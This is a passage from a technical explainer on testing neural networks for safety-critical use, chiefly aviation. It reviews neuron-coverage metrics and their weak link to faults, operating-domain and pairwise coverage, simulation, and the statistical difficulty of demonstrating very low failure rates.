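A program for this network could loop over the neurons, calculate each sum, set it to zero if it is negative, and then add the two results. If a tester enters x = 0.5 and y = 0, the sum is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the program runs every line, and its check for negative numbers is false for A and true for B. Because that check has only one condition, this single input achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC, the full set for Level A software.

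Yet the input has exercised only a quarter of what the network can do. Each neuron can be on (positive) or off (zero), and each combination, called an activation pattern, gives a different formula for the output:

| A | B | Example input (x, y) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | (0.5, 0) | x − y |
| Off | On | (0.5, 1) | x + y − 1 |
| On | On | (1, 0.5) | 2x − 1 |
| Off | Off | (0, 0.5) | 0 |

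In conventional code, a programmer would probably have written these four cases as separate branches, and coverage would have shown that the tests missed three of them.

Testing every activation pattern would be the natural replacement, but the number of patterns can double with each neuron. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Fewer may be reachable in practice, and if the network has only two inputs and all 300 neurons are in one layer, geometry limits the number to 45,151. With 300 or more inputs, every pattern may be possible, and a camera image has millions of inputs. Researchers have therefore looked for coarser measures.

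### Counting neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced the first such measure, neuron coverage. The tester picks a threshold t and counts a neuron as covered if at least one test drives its output above t:

neuron coverage = covered neurons ÷ all neurons

In most of the networks they tried, a single randomly chosen input executed all the code but covered less than 10% of the neurons, so neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, at least had room to rise with more tests. They built a program, DeepXplore, to raise it. The program takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It then changes the input step by step to try to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron no earlier test had activated. On a laptop, it took about a second on average to find an error. In one case, slightly darkening a road scene made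 a steering network turn right, into a guard rail, instead of left.

Full neuron coverage can mean little. In the toy network, with the threshold at zero, the input (1, 0.5) turns on both neurons and scores 100%, though it exercises only one of the four patterns. The score also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured coverage in eight networks with 100 images each, after scaling every layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of zero and 1.2% at 0.75.

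Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, which they treat as its normal range. Tests can then explore that range or go outside it:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Sections reached ÷ (k × neurons), after dividing each neuron's range into k equal sections |
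| Neuron boundary coverage | (Neurons that went above their range + neurons that went below it) ÷ (2 × neurons) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons that went above their range ÷ neurons |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that were ever among the k most active in their layer ÷ neurons |

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and four tests give outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. Setting k = 5 splits the range into five equal sections. The tests reach two of them, so the neuron's k-multisection coverage is 40%. One test goes above the range and none goes below, so its boundary coverage is 50%. Ma and colleagues found that standard test sets mostly keep neurons within their training ranges.

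### MC/DC for neurons

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC to neural networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Three of its authors worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research arm. The paper's closest equivalent to MC/DC, sign-sign coverage, needs two inputs for each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. Between the two inputs, both neurons in the pair must switch on or off, while every other neuron in the earlier layer stays on or off as before. A network with 300 neurons in six layers of 50 has 12,500 such pairs. Testing them all is a lot of work, but there are far fewer pairs than the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations of the neurons.

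The resemblance to MC/DC is weaker than it looks. In a rule for opening ground spoilers, a condition that stays true has the same value in both tests, so the tester knows which condition changed the outcome, whereas a neuron that stays on can still change by any amount and may also have affected the outcome. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1) switches off the first of three neurons while the other two keep their signs, and a neuron in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14. They count the pair as covered. But the second neuron also rose from 0 to 2, and its connection to the later neuron has a weight of −7, which accounts for the entire −14. If only the first neuron had changed, the later one would have dropped to zero, which their definition does not count as a change of sign. Sun and colleagues recognise that directly copying MC/DC misses some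 of a network's behaviour, and they add three criteria that take changes in value into account.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates this measure along with neuron coverage and the DeepGauge family of metrics. The paper applies the tool to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network that helps a taxiing aircraft follow the runway centreline.

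### Measuring surprise

Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, started from the training data instead. The outputs of a chosen set of neurons for one input form a list of numbers called an activation trace. In the toy network, the input (0.5, 0) has the trace (0.5, 0). If the traces of the training examples crowd around that point, a test with the trace (0.5, 0.1) is unsurprising and one with the trace (0.5, 3) is very surprising. One version of the measure estimates how densely the training traces t₁ to tₙ surround the trace t of a new input:

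density(t) = [K(t − t₁) + … + K(t − tₙ)] ÷ n

surprise(t) = −log density(t)

K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces coincide. Surprise coverage divides the scale of surprise into bands and counts how many the tests reach. Kim wants tests that are surprising but not excessively so, which means the scale needs an upper limit. An image of random static, for example, would be extremely surprising but a poor test of an aircraft detector.

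Later proposals count combinations of neurons within a layer or paths through several layers, as the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes. One of the most prominent, neural coverage (NLC), uses no thresholds and measures how widely the outputs of the neurons in a layer spread and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) doubt that NLC is a coverage measure. Coverage should never fall when a tester adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a maximum, so that the tester knows when to stop. NLC meets none of these requirements. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors of NLC proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the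 score then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%.

An assessor would also have to decide which of these measures to accept. *ADEPT* (2026), which presents a common software framework for the measures, notes that practitioners struggle to select and apply them.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Early support came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Ma and colleagues used four attack methods to add such examples to ordinary test sets for five systems, and coverage rose. They took this as a sign that higher coverage could mean a better chance of finding defects.

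*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults earlier researchers credited to high coverage were probably found because the researchers were searching for failures. Adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, so a search for them will succeed almost anywhere.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. They used six classifiers, trained on handwritten digits or small colour photographs, and two networks that steer a car from camera images. The networks had between 478 and about 563,000 neurons. To make tests, the team altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack methods, Carlini–Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD), adding a term that pushed the search towards activating more neurons. By varying the strength of that term and other settings, they produced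 2,095 test sets. For each network they then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that the network got wrong. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation. With the threshold at 0.2, Harel-Canada and colleagues obtained these results:

| Network | Task | Correlation, CW attack | Correlation, PGD attack |
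|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | Digits | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10 | Digits | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Conv1DNet | Digits | No value | −0.37 |
| Conv2DNet | Digits | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| ResNet56 | Photographs | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | Photographs | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| DAVE2 | Steering | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| DAVE2-N | Steering | No value | −0.10 |

Across all four thresholds, only two of the 64 combinations showed a strong positive correlation, which the team defined as at least 0.7. Both came from FCNet10 under the CW attack. FCNet5, which has a similar design with half as many layers, showed weak and mostly negative correlations under the same attack.

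Raising coverage also distorted the tests. In one trial the team altered 300 digit images, 30 of each digit, until neuron coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of them as an 8, apparently because images of 8s activate more neurons to begin with.

The design of the experiment may explain some of the negative results. The search optimized for errors and coverage at the same time, and its average success rate fell from 65% when coverage had no weight to 35% when it had the most. This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against this misuse, but they do not call the measure useless. The results do not show whether a set of ordinary, unaltered images with higher coverage exposes more faults.

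In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) studied that question with five networks and four image datasets. A network may misread fifty images for the same reason, so they grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

Geometric diversity, a measure that does not use the tested network, did better and correlated positively with faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate, publicly available network to turn each image into a list of features, then calculated the volume of the shape that these lists span. For two lists, treated as vectors of length 1, the squared volume is 1 if they are at right angles, about 0.03 if they are ten degrees apart, and 0 if they are identical. The measure depends on the features capturing the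 differences that matter, however, and a feature network trained on everyday photographs might be a poor judge of variety in infrared images.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when developers retrain a network on the failures they found in testing. In experiments with eight models and three data sets, higher coverage did not consistently produce a network that was more accurate under attack.

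In the newest replication, *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues studied language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and added 5,000 altered copies. In one version of the test the changes were harmless, such as a typing error that left the answer unchanged, and in the other they made the model fail. For models of Llama-2's type, the harmless copies raised strong neuron activation coverage by 21.8 percentage points and the copies that caused failures raised it by 22.6. Averaged over all measures and models, the copies that caused failures added only about 0.3 points more than the harmless ones. Coverage therefore rose mainly because the texts were new, whether or not they exposed errors.

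Ren and colleagues found that coverage can detect repetitive test sets. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, it correctly ranked a varied set of texts above sets made of slightly altered copies of a small sample. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had found no correlation between coverage and diversity, but they compared sets of natural images. Both results can be right if coverage picks up extreme repetition and little else. Low coverage would then be a useful warning to a developer that the tests are repetitive, but high coverage would give an assessor only weak evidence that they are thorough.

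Engineers can ask which requirement an untested line of ordinary code serves, but a neuron that stays inactive during testing normally has no corresponding requirement.

### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Defenders of neuron coverage reply that it can help in searching for test inputs even if it cannot show when testing is sufficient. Testers of ordinary software often use code coverage this way, in a technique called fuzzing. A program randomly changes existing inputs, keeps any changed input that reaches new code, and then changes that input further.

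Ren and colleagues tried this on their language models, starting from 1,000 texts and generating 10,000 altered versions for each strategy. Random changes alone produced 1,589 failures. Guiding the changes by neuron coverage produced 1,604, hardly more, but neuron boundary coverage produced 1,815 and strong neuron activation coverage 1,801. Using all three together produced 2,045, 29% more than random changes, and took about four and a half minutes of extra computing. On tasks where the model writes text, the extra time was about two hours.

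That is a real benefit, though coverage may not account for all of it. The random method altered only the original texts, whereas the guided search could alter the same text repeatedly, and several changes together are more likely to cause a failure than one. A fairer comparison would let the random method accumulate changes too. Yan and colleagues also found that coverage-guided methods usually alter images more, and more visibly, than ordinary attacks do. They compare using such images to giving a program inputs it was never meant to accept.

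### Covering the operating domain

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that measures tied to a network's structure take a lot of effort to use when developers retrain repeatedly. They argue that testing gives more assurance if developers also use measures that don't depend on the structure. The obvious candidate is how much of the operating domain the tests cover.

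The developer begins by listing the conditions that could affect performance and choosing a range for each. EASA asks for this at two levels. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* explains that the developer describes the conditions for the whole system, then a more detailed set for the learned component, and traces one to the other. For a network that detects other aircraft, the system-level list might include the other aircraft's distance and type, and the component-level list might include its size in pixels, which depends on distance, type and the camera.

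Suppose the final list has ten conditions: time of day, visibility, cloud, rain or snow, season, position of the sun, background, type of aircraft, distance, and direction of approach. The developer divides each into four values. For distance, these are under 500 metres, 500 metres to 1 kilometre, 1 to 2 kilometres, and 2 to 4 kilometres. This gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which is too many to test in flight.

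Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each condition appear at least once with every value of every other condition. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 in total. One test covers 45 of these at once. This is why a few dozen tests are enough, and one construction needs only 28:

1. For five conditions with four values each, mathematicians know an arrangement of 16 tests in which any two conditions show all 16 combinations.
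2. Use that arrangement for conditions 1 to 5, and copy it for conditions 6 to 10, so that condition 6 always has the same value as condition 1, condition 7 the same as condition 2, and so on. The 16 tests now cover every pair except the unequal combinations of a condition and its copy.
3. There are 12 ways to choose two different values in order. For each, add one test that gives the first value to all of conditions 1 to 5 and the second to all of conditions 6 to 10.

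Some combinations may be impossible, such as snow in a summer desert, and the developer has to exclude these and rearrange the rest.

Pairwise tests can miss any failure that needs three conditions at once. A network might cope with any two of low sun, snow on the ground and a white aircraft, yet lose a white aircraft against snow when the sun is low. Ten conditions have 7,680 three-way combinations. Each test covers 120 of them, so 28 tests cover at most 3,360, which is less than half. Covering all of them takes at least 64 tests, and covering every four-way combination takes at least 256.

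The technique comes from conventional software, where many faults appear whenever two particular settings are combined. Testing each pair once may be enough there, because the program will usually fail every time a faulty pair occurs. A learned component could detect a white aircraft over snow in one image and miss it in the next, so each combination needs many images. The method also does not test conditions that the developer left off the list, such as scratches on the camera window.

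Combinatorial coverage describes only the tests, so a developer can reach 100% pairwise coverage before the network has processed any images. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reports that all but one of the measures it examines can be calculated without running the system. The exception is the number of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect.

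When nobody can list the important conditions, software can try to find them. Kim and colleagues describe input domain coverage, in which a second network compresses each image into a small set of features and the tester counts combinations of those features. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. Its drawback for certification is that the features may have no names, so if a combination of feature 3 and feature 7 is missing, it is hard to tell the people collecting images what to look for.

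### Complete and representative data

EASA expects the developer to use the component's list of conditions to check whether the data are complete and representative. Data are complete if they include every part of the domain, and representative if they include each part about as often as it occurs in service. These aims can conflict. If one flight hour in a thousand combines dusk with falling snow, a representative set of 10,000 images would include about ten taken in those conditions, far too few to judge performance in them. Adding 500 more such images would make the set more complete but less representative.

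One solution is to measure performance separately in each condition and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. For a pedestrian detector that does better by day than at night, a test set with equal numbers of day and night images can provide both accuracy figures. The expected accuracy for any mix of day and night driving is then the weighted average of the two. The developer needs enough images in every condition and a reliable estimate of how often each occurs. If the detector is later used in a different mix of conditions, the developer may only need to change the weights.

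Checking one condition at a time can miss gaps in a data set. Half the images could be taken at night and half could show snow, matching the proportions in service, without any image showing snow at night. Checking combinations of conditions would reveal this gap, but the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of images. Images in the same category may also resemble each other in ways that the labels don't record. For example, ten thousand night images from one airport still sample only one of the world's airports.

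EASA commissioned a two-year study of these problems, the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, funded by the European Union's Horizon Europe programme. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and presented detailed results in July 2024. They investigated the representativeness of data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness, and assessed methods and tools on aviation examples. They aimed to find concrete ways for developers to meet EASA's objectives for learning assurance. EASA used the early findings in its guidance and intended the final report to support its rulemaking. But as of November 2025 it still left the choice of tools and processes to developers, so a developer has to propose a method of showing that the data are adequate and persuade the authority to accept it.

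### What simulation can add

Simulation can fill the gaps. A simulator can put a white aircraft over snow at dusk on a collision course, which would be too dangerous to test with real aircraft, and it supplies the correct answer with every image. It can also change one condition while holding the others fixed. Simulating even a million combinations of conditions may be feasible.

The results are useful only if the network responds to simulated images as it would to real ones. Small changes that people barely notice can alter a network's answer, so it isn't enough for the images to look realistic to people. DeepXplore, for example, imitates changes in light by making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, but a real dusk also changes shadows, colours and sensor noise. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that many of the road scenes produced by DeepXplore and a similar program had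 become completely white but still had the original steering angle as the correct answer, so failing such a test doesn't show a fault in the network.

Developers can validate a simulator by recreating real flights in it and running the network on both the real and simulated versions. They should compare the answers scene by scene, because the network could miss 2% of aircraft in both real and simulated haze but miss different aircraft for different reasons. The simulator would then be a poor guide to which situations are dangerous.

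This comparison requires real images, but developers most want simulation for conditions where they have few or none. They can validate the simulator for haze and low sun separately and assume it also handles the two together, but they should state in the safety argument that this is an assumption about the physics of light and the camera. A few real flights in both haze and low sun would test that assumption better than another million simulated images.

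## Estimating failure rates from tests

A learned component will sometimes be wrong, and the people approving it need to know how often. They can estimate this by running it many times in realistic conditions and counting the failures. This works well when failures are fairly common, but confirming the very low failure rates that aviation allows for its most critical functions would take far more trials than anyone can run.

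### How many trials are enough

Suppose a component has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and that the trials are independent, so one result tells you nothing about the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks a small probability α, often 5%, and runs enough trials that a component with failure probability p would have no more than that chance of getting through them all:

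(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ p, approximately

For α = 5%, ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, and the tester needs about 3/p trials. The same formula works for a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of trials:

| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Time for 100 units running continuously, 95% confidence |
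|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 3,400 years |

"95% confidence" means that a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a component that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Components that meet the limit often fail this test. One whose true failure rate is half the limit passes only 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time.

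If the component fails once, the tester can still reach the same conclusion with a longer test. The chance of at most one failure in n trials is about (1 + np) × e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np reaches 4.74. For a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, a single failure raises the required test from 300,000 hours to 474,000. Two failures raise it to 630,000 and ten to 1.7 million. Before starting, the tester has to decide how many failures to allow. A tester who plans for 300,000 hours without failure, but extends the test to 474,000 if one occurs, would accept a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

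These estimates assume that nobody changes the component during the test. In practice, engineers who see a failure want to fix it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failures. For a neural network, the fix is often retraining, which can change every weight.

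### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 set out the case against relying on tests when failure rates are very low. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before failing. A tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

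Developers can lower a program's failure rate by repeatedly testing it and fixing the faults they find, then fit a curve to the falling rate and extend it to predict later rates. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the curve held, 23 fixes would be enough to reach the target failure rate, but the last faults would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

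Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times the estimated mean. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

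Their best-known result concerns a program that has not failed at all. Suppose the tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure. On their way of representing ignorance, the chance that the program survives a further t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To get an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure.

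Running several versions of a program side by side does not avoid the problem. The tester would then need to know how often the versions fail together, and Butler and Finelli show that measuring this takes just as long.

Software may still be that reliable, but nobody could know it before a very long period of service. Aviation authorities refused to set failure rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that the authorities wanted a very low failure probability but would accept weaker evidence because nobody could prove it. They suggested designing systems so that the software doesn't need to be as reliable. As an example, they cited British nuclear guidelines, which didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A developer can support a claim of that failure rate with 30,000 failure-free demands.

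There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can try ten a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They doubt that many real-time systems are like this, and the tester still has to know the right answer to every input. Ashmore, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He thinks that developers who can quantify it but merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

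An image network gets only part of this benefit. It can process stored images much faster than a camera supplies them, but it also handles tens of thousands of images an hour in service, and someone has to determine the correct answer for each test image.

### Miles driven by driverless cars

Cars offer a practical test of these arguments, because human drivers provide a benchmark and a large fleet covers a lot of miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to match American drivers at 95% confidence:

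| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

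A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars cut deaths by 5% instead of 20%, demonstrating the improvement would take 215 billion miles. The benchmark also changes, since the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. That test is now under way. According to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo's robotaxis have driven 271 million miles without a driver, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance.

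This is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. A single death raises it to 435 million, and showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 11 billion. Estimating the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 25%, a margin far smaller than the difference from human drivers.

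Most safety-critical systems will not have this kind of evidence. Waymo gathered it by carrying the public, but few weapons or power station controls have thousands of copies in daily use. The benchmark for cars is also lenient compared with the one for airliners. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is about one per 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

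### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing begins, such as how carefully the developers worked or how an earlier version performed. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the test results, but it normally requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few experts could honestly do.

Conservative Bayesian methods require only a partial statement of an expert's beliefs. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who makes a single claim about a system's probability of failure. The assessor assumes the worst about everything the expert left unsaid. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance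 that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is about one in a hundred, almost all of it due to the expert's 1% doubt.

Testing helps because a system that always fails would soon be found out. After some failure-free running, the most dangerous possibility left is a failure rate just above the limit. If the assessor starts with confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and the limit is b, then after t hours without failure:

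confidence that the limit is met ≥ θe^(−εt) ÷ [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−bt)]

Suppose the limit is one failure in 100,000 hours and an assessor is already 90% sure that the rate is no more than one failure in a million hours. The assessor becomes 95% sure that the component meets the limit after 83,000 failure-free hours, instead of the 300,000 needed for 95% confidence without prior evidence. The assessor's 95% really is a degree of belief. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 327,000 failure-free hours, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed.

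When the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, even strong prior evidence is not enough. An assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is ten times better than required would still need 830 million hours of testing to become 95% sure. If the team can run only 300,000 hours, the assessor must start at about 94.999% to finish at 95%, so the test adds almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different calculation. They showed that an observer who believes in a median life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed it beforehand.

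So the argument depends on where the prior confidence comes from. It could come from the developer's record. If a method has succeeded in n projects out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it at the start, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes give 90%. But each earlier project must have achieved the low failure rate, which is very hard to establish, and the new project must be similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, and say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity.

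Learned components make this harder. An assessor of conventional software can have some confidence that the program is perfect, as in the argument Rushby presents. A network that has misread some of its test images is not perfect, so confidence in it has to come from a claim that its errors rarely lead to a system failure.

### From single images to system failures

Developers usually measure the share of individual images a network gets right, whereas a safety limit applies to the whole system over an hour or a flight. Suppose a camera takes 10 images a second and the network is 99.9% accurate. The network will process 36,000 images an hour and get about 36 wrong. A single error may do no harm if the system waits for several images before acting, so assume that only three errors in a row are dangerous.

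If errors are independent, the network gets any three successive images wrong with probability 0.001³, or one in a billion. At 36,000 images an hour, that happens 0.000036 times an hour, or about once in three years of continuous use. But images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and whatever caused an error in one is probably still there in the next. If each error is followed by another with probability 0.9, the network is still 99.9% accurate, with 36 errors an hour, but three in a row occur about 29 times an hour (36 × 0.9 × 0.9). Many of these overlap, and they come from about three separate runs of errors.

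The same correlation makes test sets less informative than they look. With these figures, about 19 successive images provide as much information about the error rate as one independent image, so a million frames of video provide about as much as 53,000 independent images.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works from the safety limit down to the network, using a system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a No Entry sign. Pilots look out for these signs anyway, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, and the safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image independently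 with probability m, the chance of this is:

P(sign missed) = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)^(12 − i)

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result stays within the limit if m is at most 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses one image in ten would then miss about one sign in 20,000.

Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are not independent, and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify them. This restriction matters because, in the extreme case where the network misses a given sign in all 12 images or in none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. A developer who tested only single images could meet the image requirement and still have an unsafe system. Testing whole approaches to signs avoids assuming that the images are independent, and about 15,000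 independent approaches without a missed sign would support the limit at 95% confidence. This would require a lot of taxiing, but it is possible, mainly because the failure is minor.

### When the tests do not represent use

Every calculation so far assumes that each kind of case is as likely to occur in testing as in service. Littlewood and Strigini warn that testers cannot use a program's measured reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another.

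The possible error is easy to work out. Suppose the tests leave out conditions that make up a fraction w of real use, and the failure rate in the remaining conditions is p. In the worst case, the system fails whenever it meets the missing conditions:

failure probability in use ≤ (1 − w) × p + w

If the tests support a failure rate limit of one in 100,000 but leave out conditions that occupy one hour in 10,000, the true rate could be about eleven times the limit. More tests of the same kind would lower the estimate of p, the failure rate in the tested conditions, but would not reduce w, the share of time spent in the missing ones. For a limit of one in a billion, the missing conditions could occupy no more than 36 seconds in ten million hours of flying. No description of an operating domain is anywhere near that complete, so a developer claiming such a limit needs some other reason to believe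 that the system copes with unfamiliar conditions.

Confidence levels do not include uncertainty about whether the test data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. A tester can honestly report 99% confidence and be wrong because no one collected images in freezing fog.

### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for high-risk AI systems and illustrate it with an automatic braking system held to aviation's limit of one in a billion. First, an authority publicly sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate, such as glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The developer then tests the network as follows:

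1. Draw a random sample of images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly disturbed copies of each one, and record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescale them if they do not.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause a failure.
5. Average the results over all the images, and add a margin for sampling error using a general formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

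The developer can use the curve to predict how common failures are without waiting for them to happen, and an outside body can repeat the test without access to the weights. On small collision-avoidance networks where exact calculation is possible, the method's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

For a failure rate of one in a billion, however, the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. On a normal curve, a failure that rare lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a thousand samples rarely reach much beyond three. A good fit in the middle is little evidence about the far end. If one disturbance in 100,000 hits a narrow region where the network fails, a thousand samples will miss that region 99 times in 100. Levy and Perl list this danger. They also report that language models' scores often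 do not follow a normal distribution when the input contains random typing errors. Estimates in one such test were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, which is excellent for most purposes, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

The sampling margin is an even bigger obstacle. Hoeffding's inequality requires about ln(1/α) ÷ 2m² samples for a margin of m at confidence 1 − α. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 million years to test at a thousand images a second. Counting failures directly would take far fewer trials, about 4.6 billion, provided none failed. Pai applies the inequality with a more realistic margin of 0.012, which requires 26,393 independent images.

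The braking limit is also a failure rate per hour, while the test gives a probability per disturbed image. At 10 images a second, if every misclassified image counted as a failure, a limit of one failure in a billion hours would allow about one misclassification in 36 trillion images. The test starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out the ordinary mistakes, which a 99.9% accurate network would make 36 times an hour at that rate. Levy and Perl call their braking example a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

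The first stage of their proposal is more useful than the second. If an authority publishes the limit and the conditions before testing starts, a developer can't choose them to suit the results. If the limit were one failure in a thousand trials, the developer could support it with 3,000 independent failure-free trials, without assuming a bell curve.

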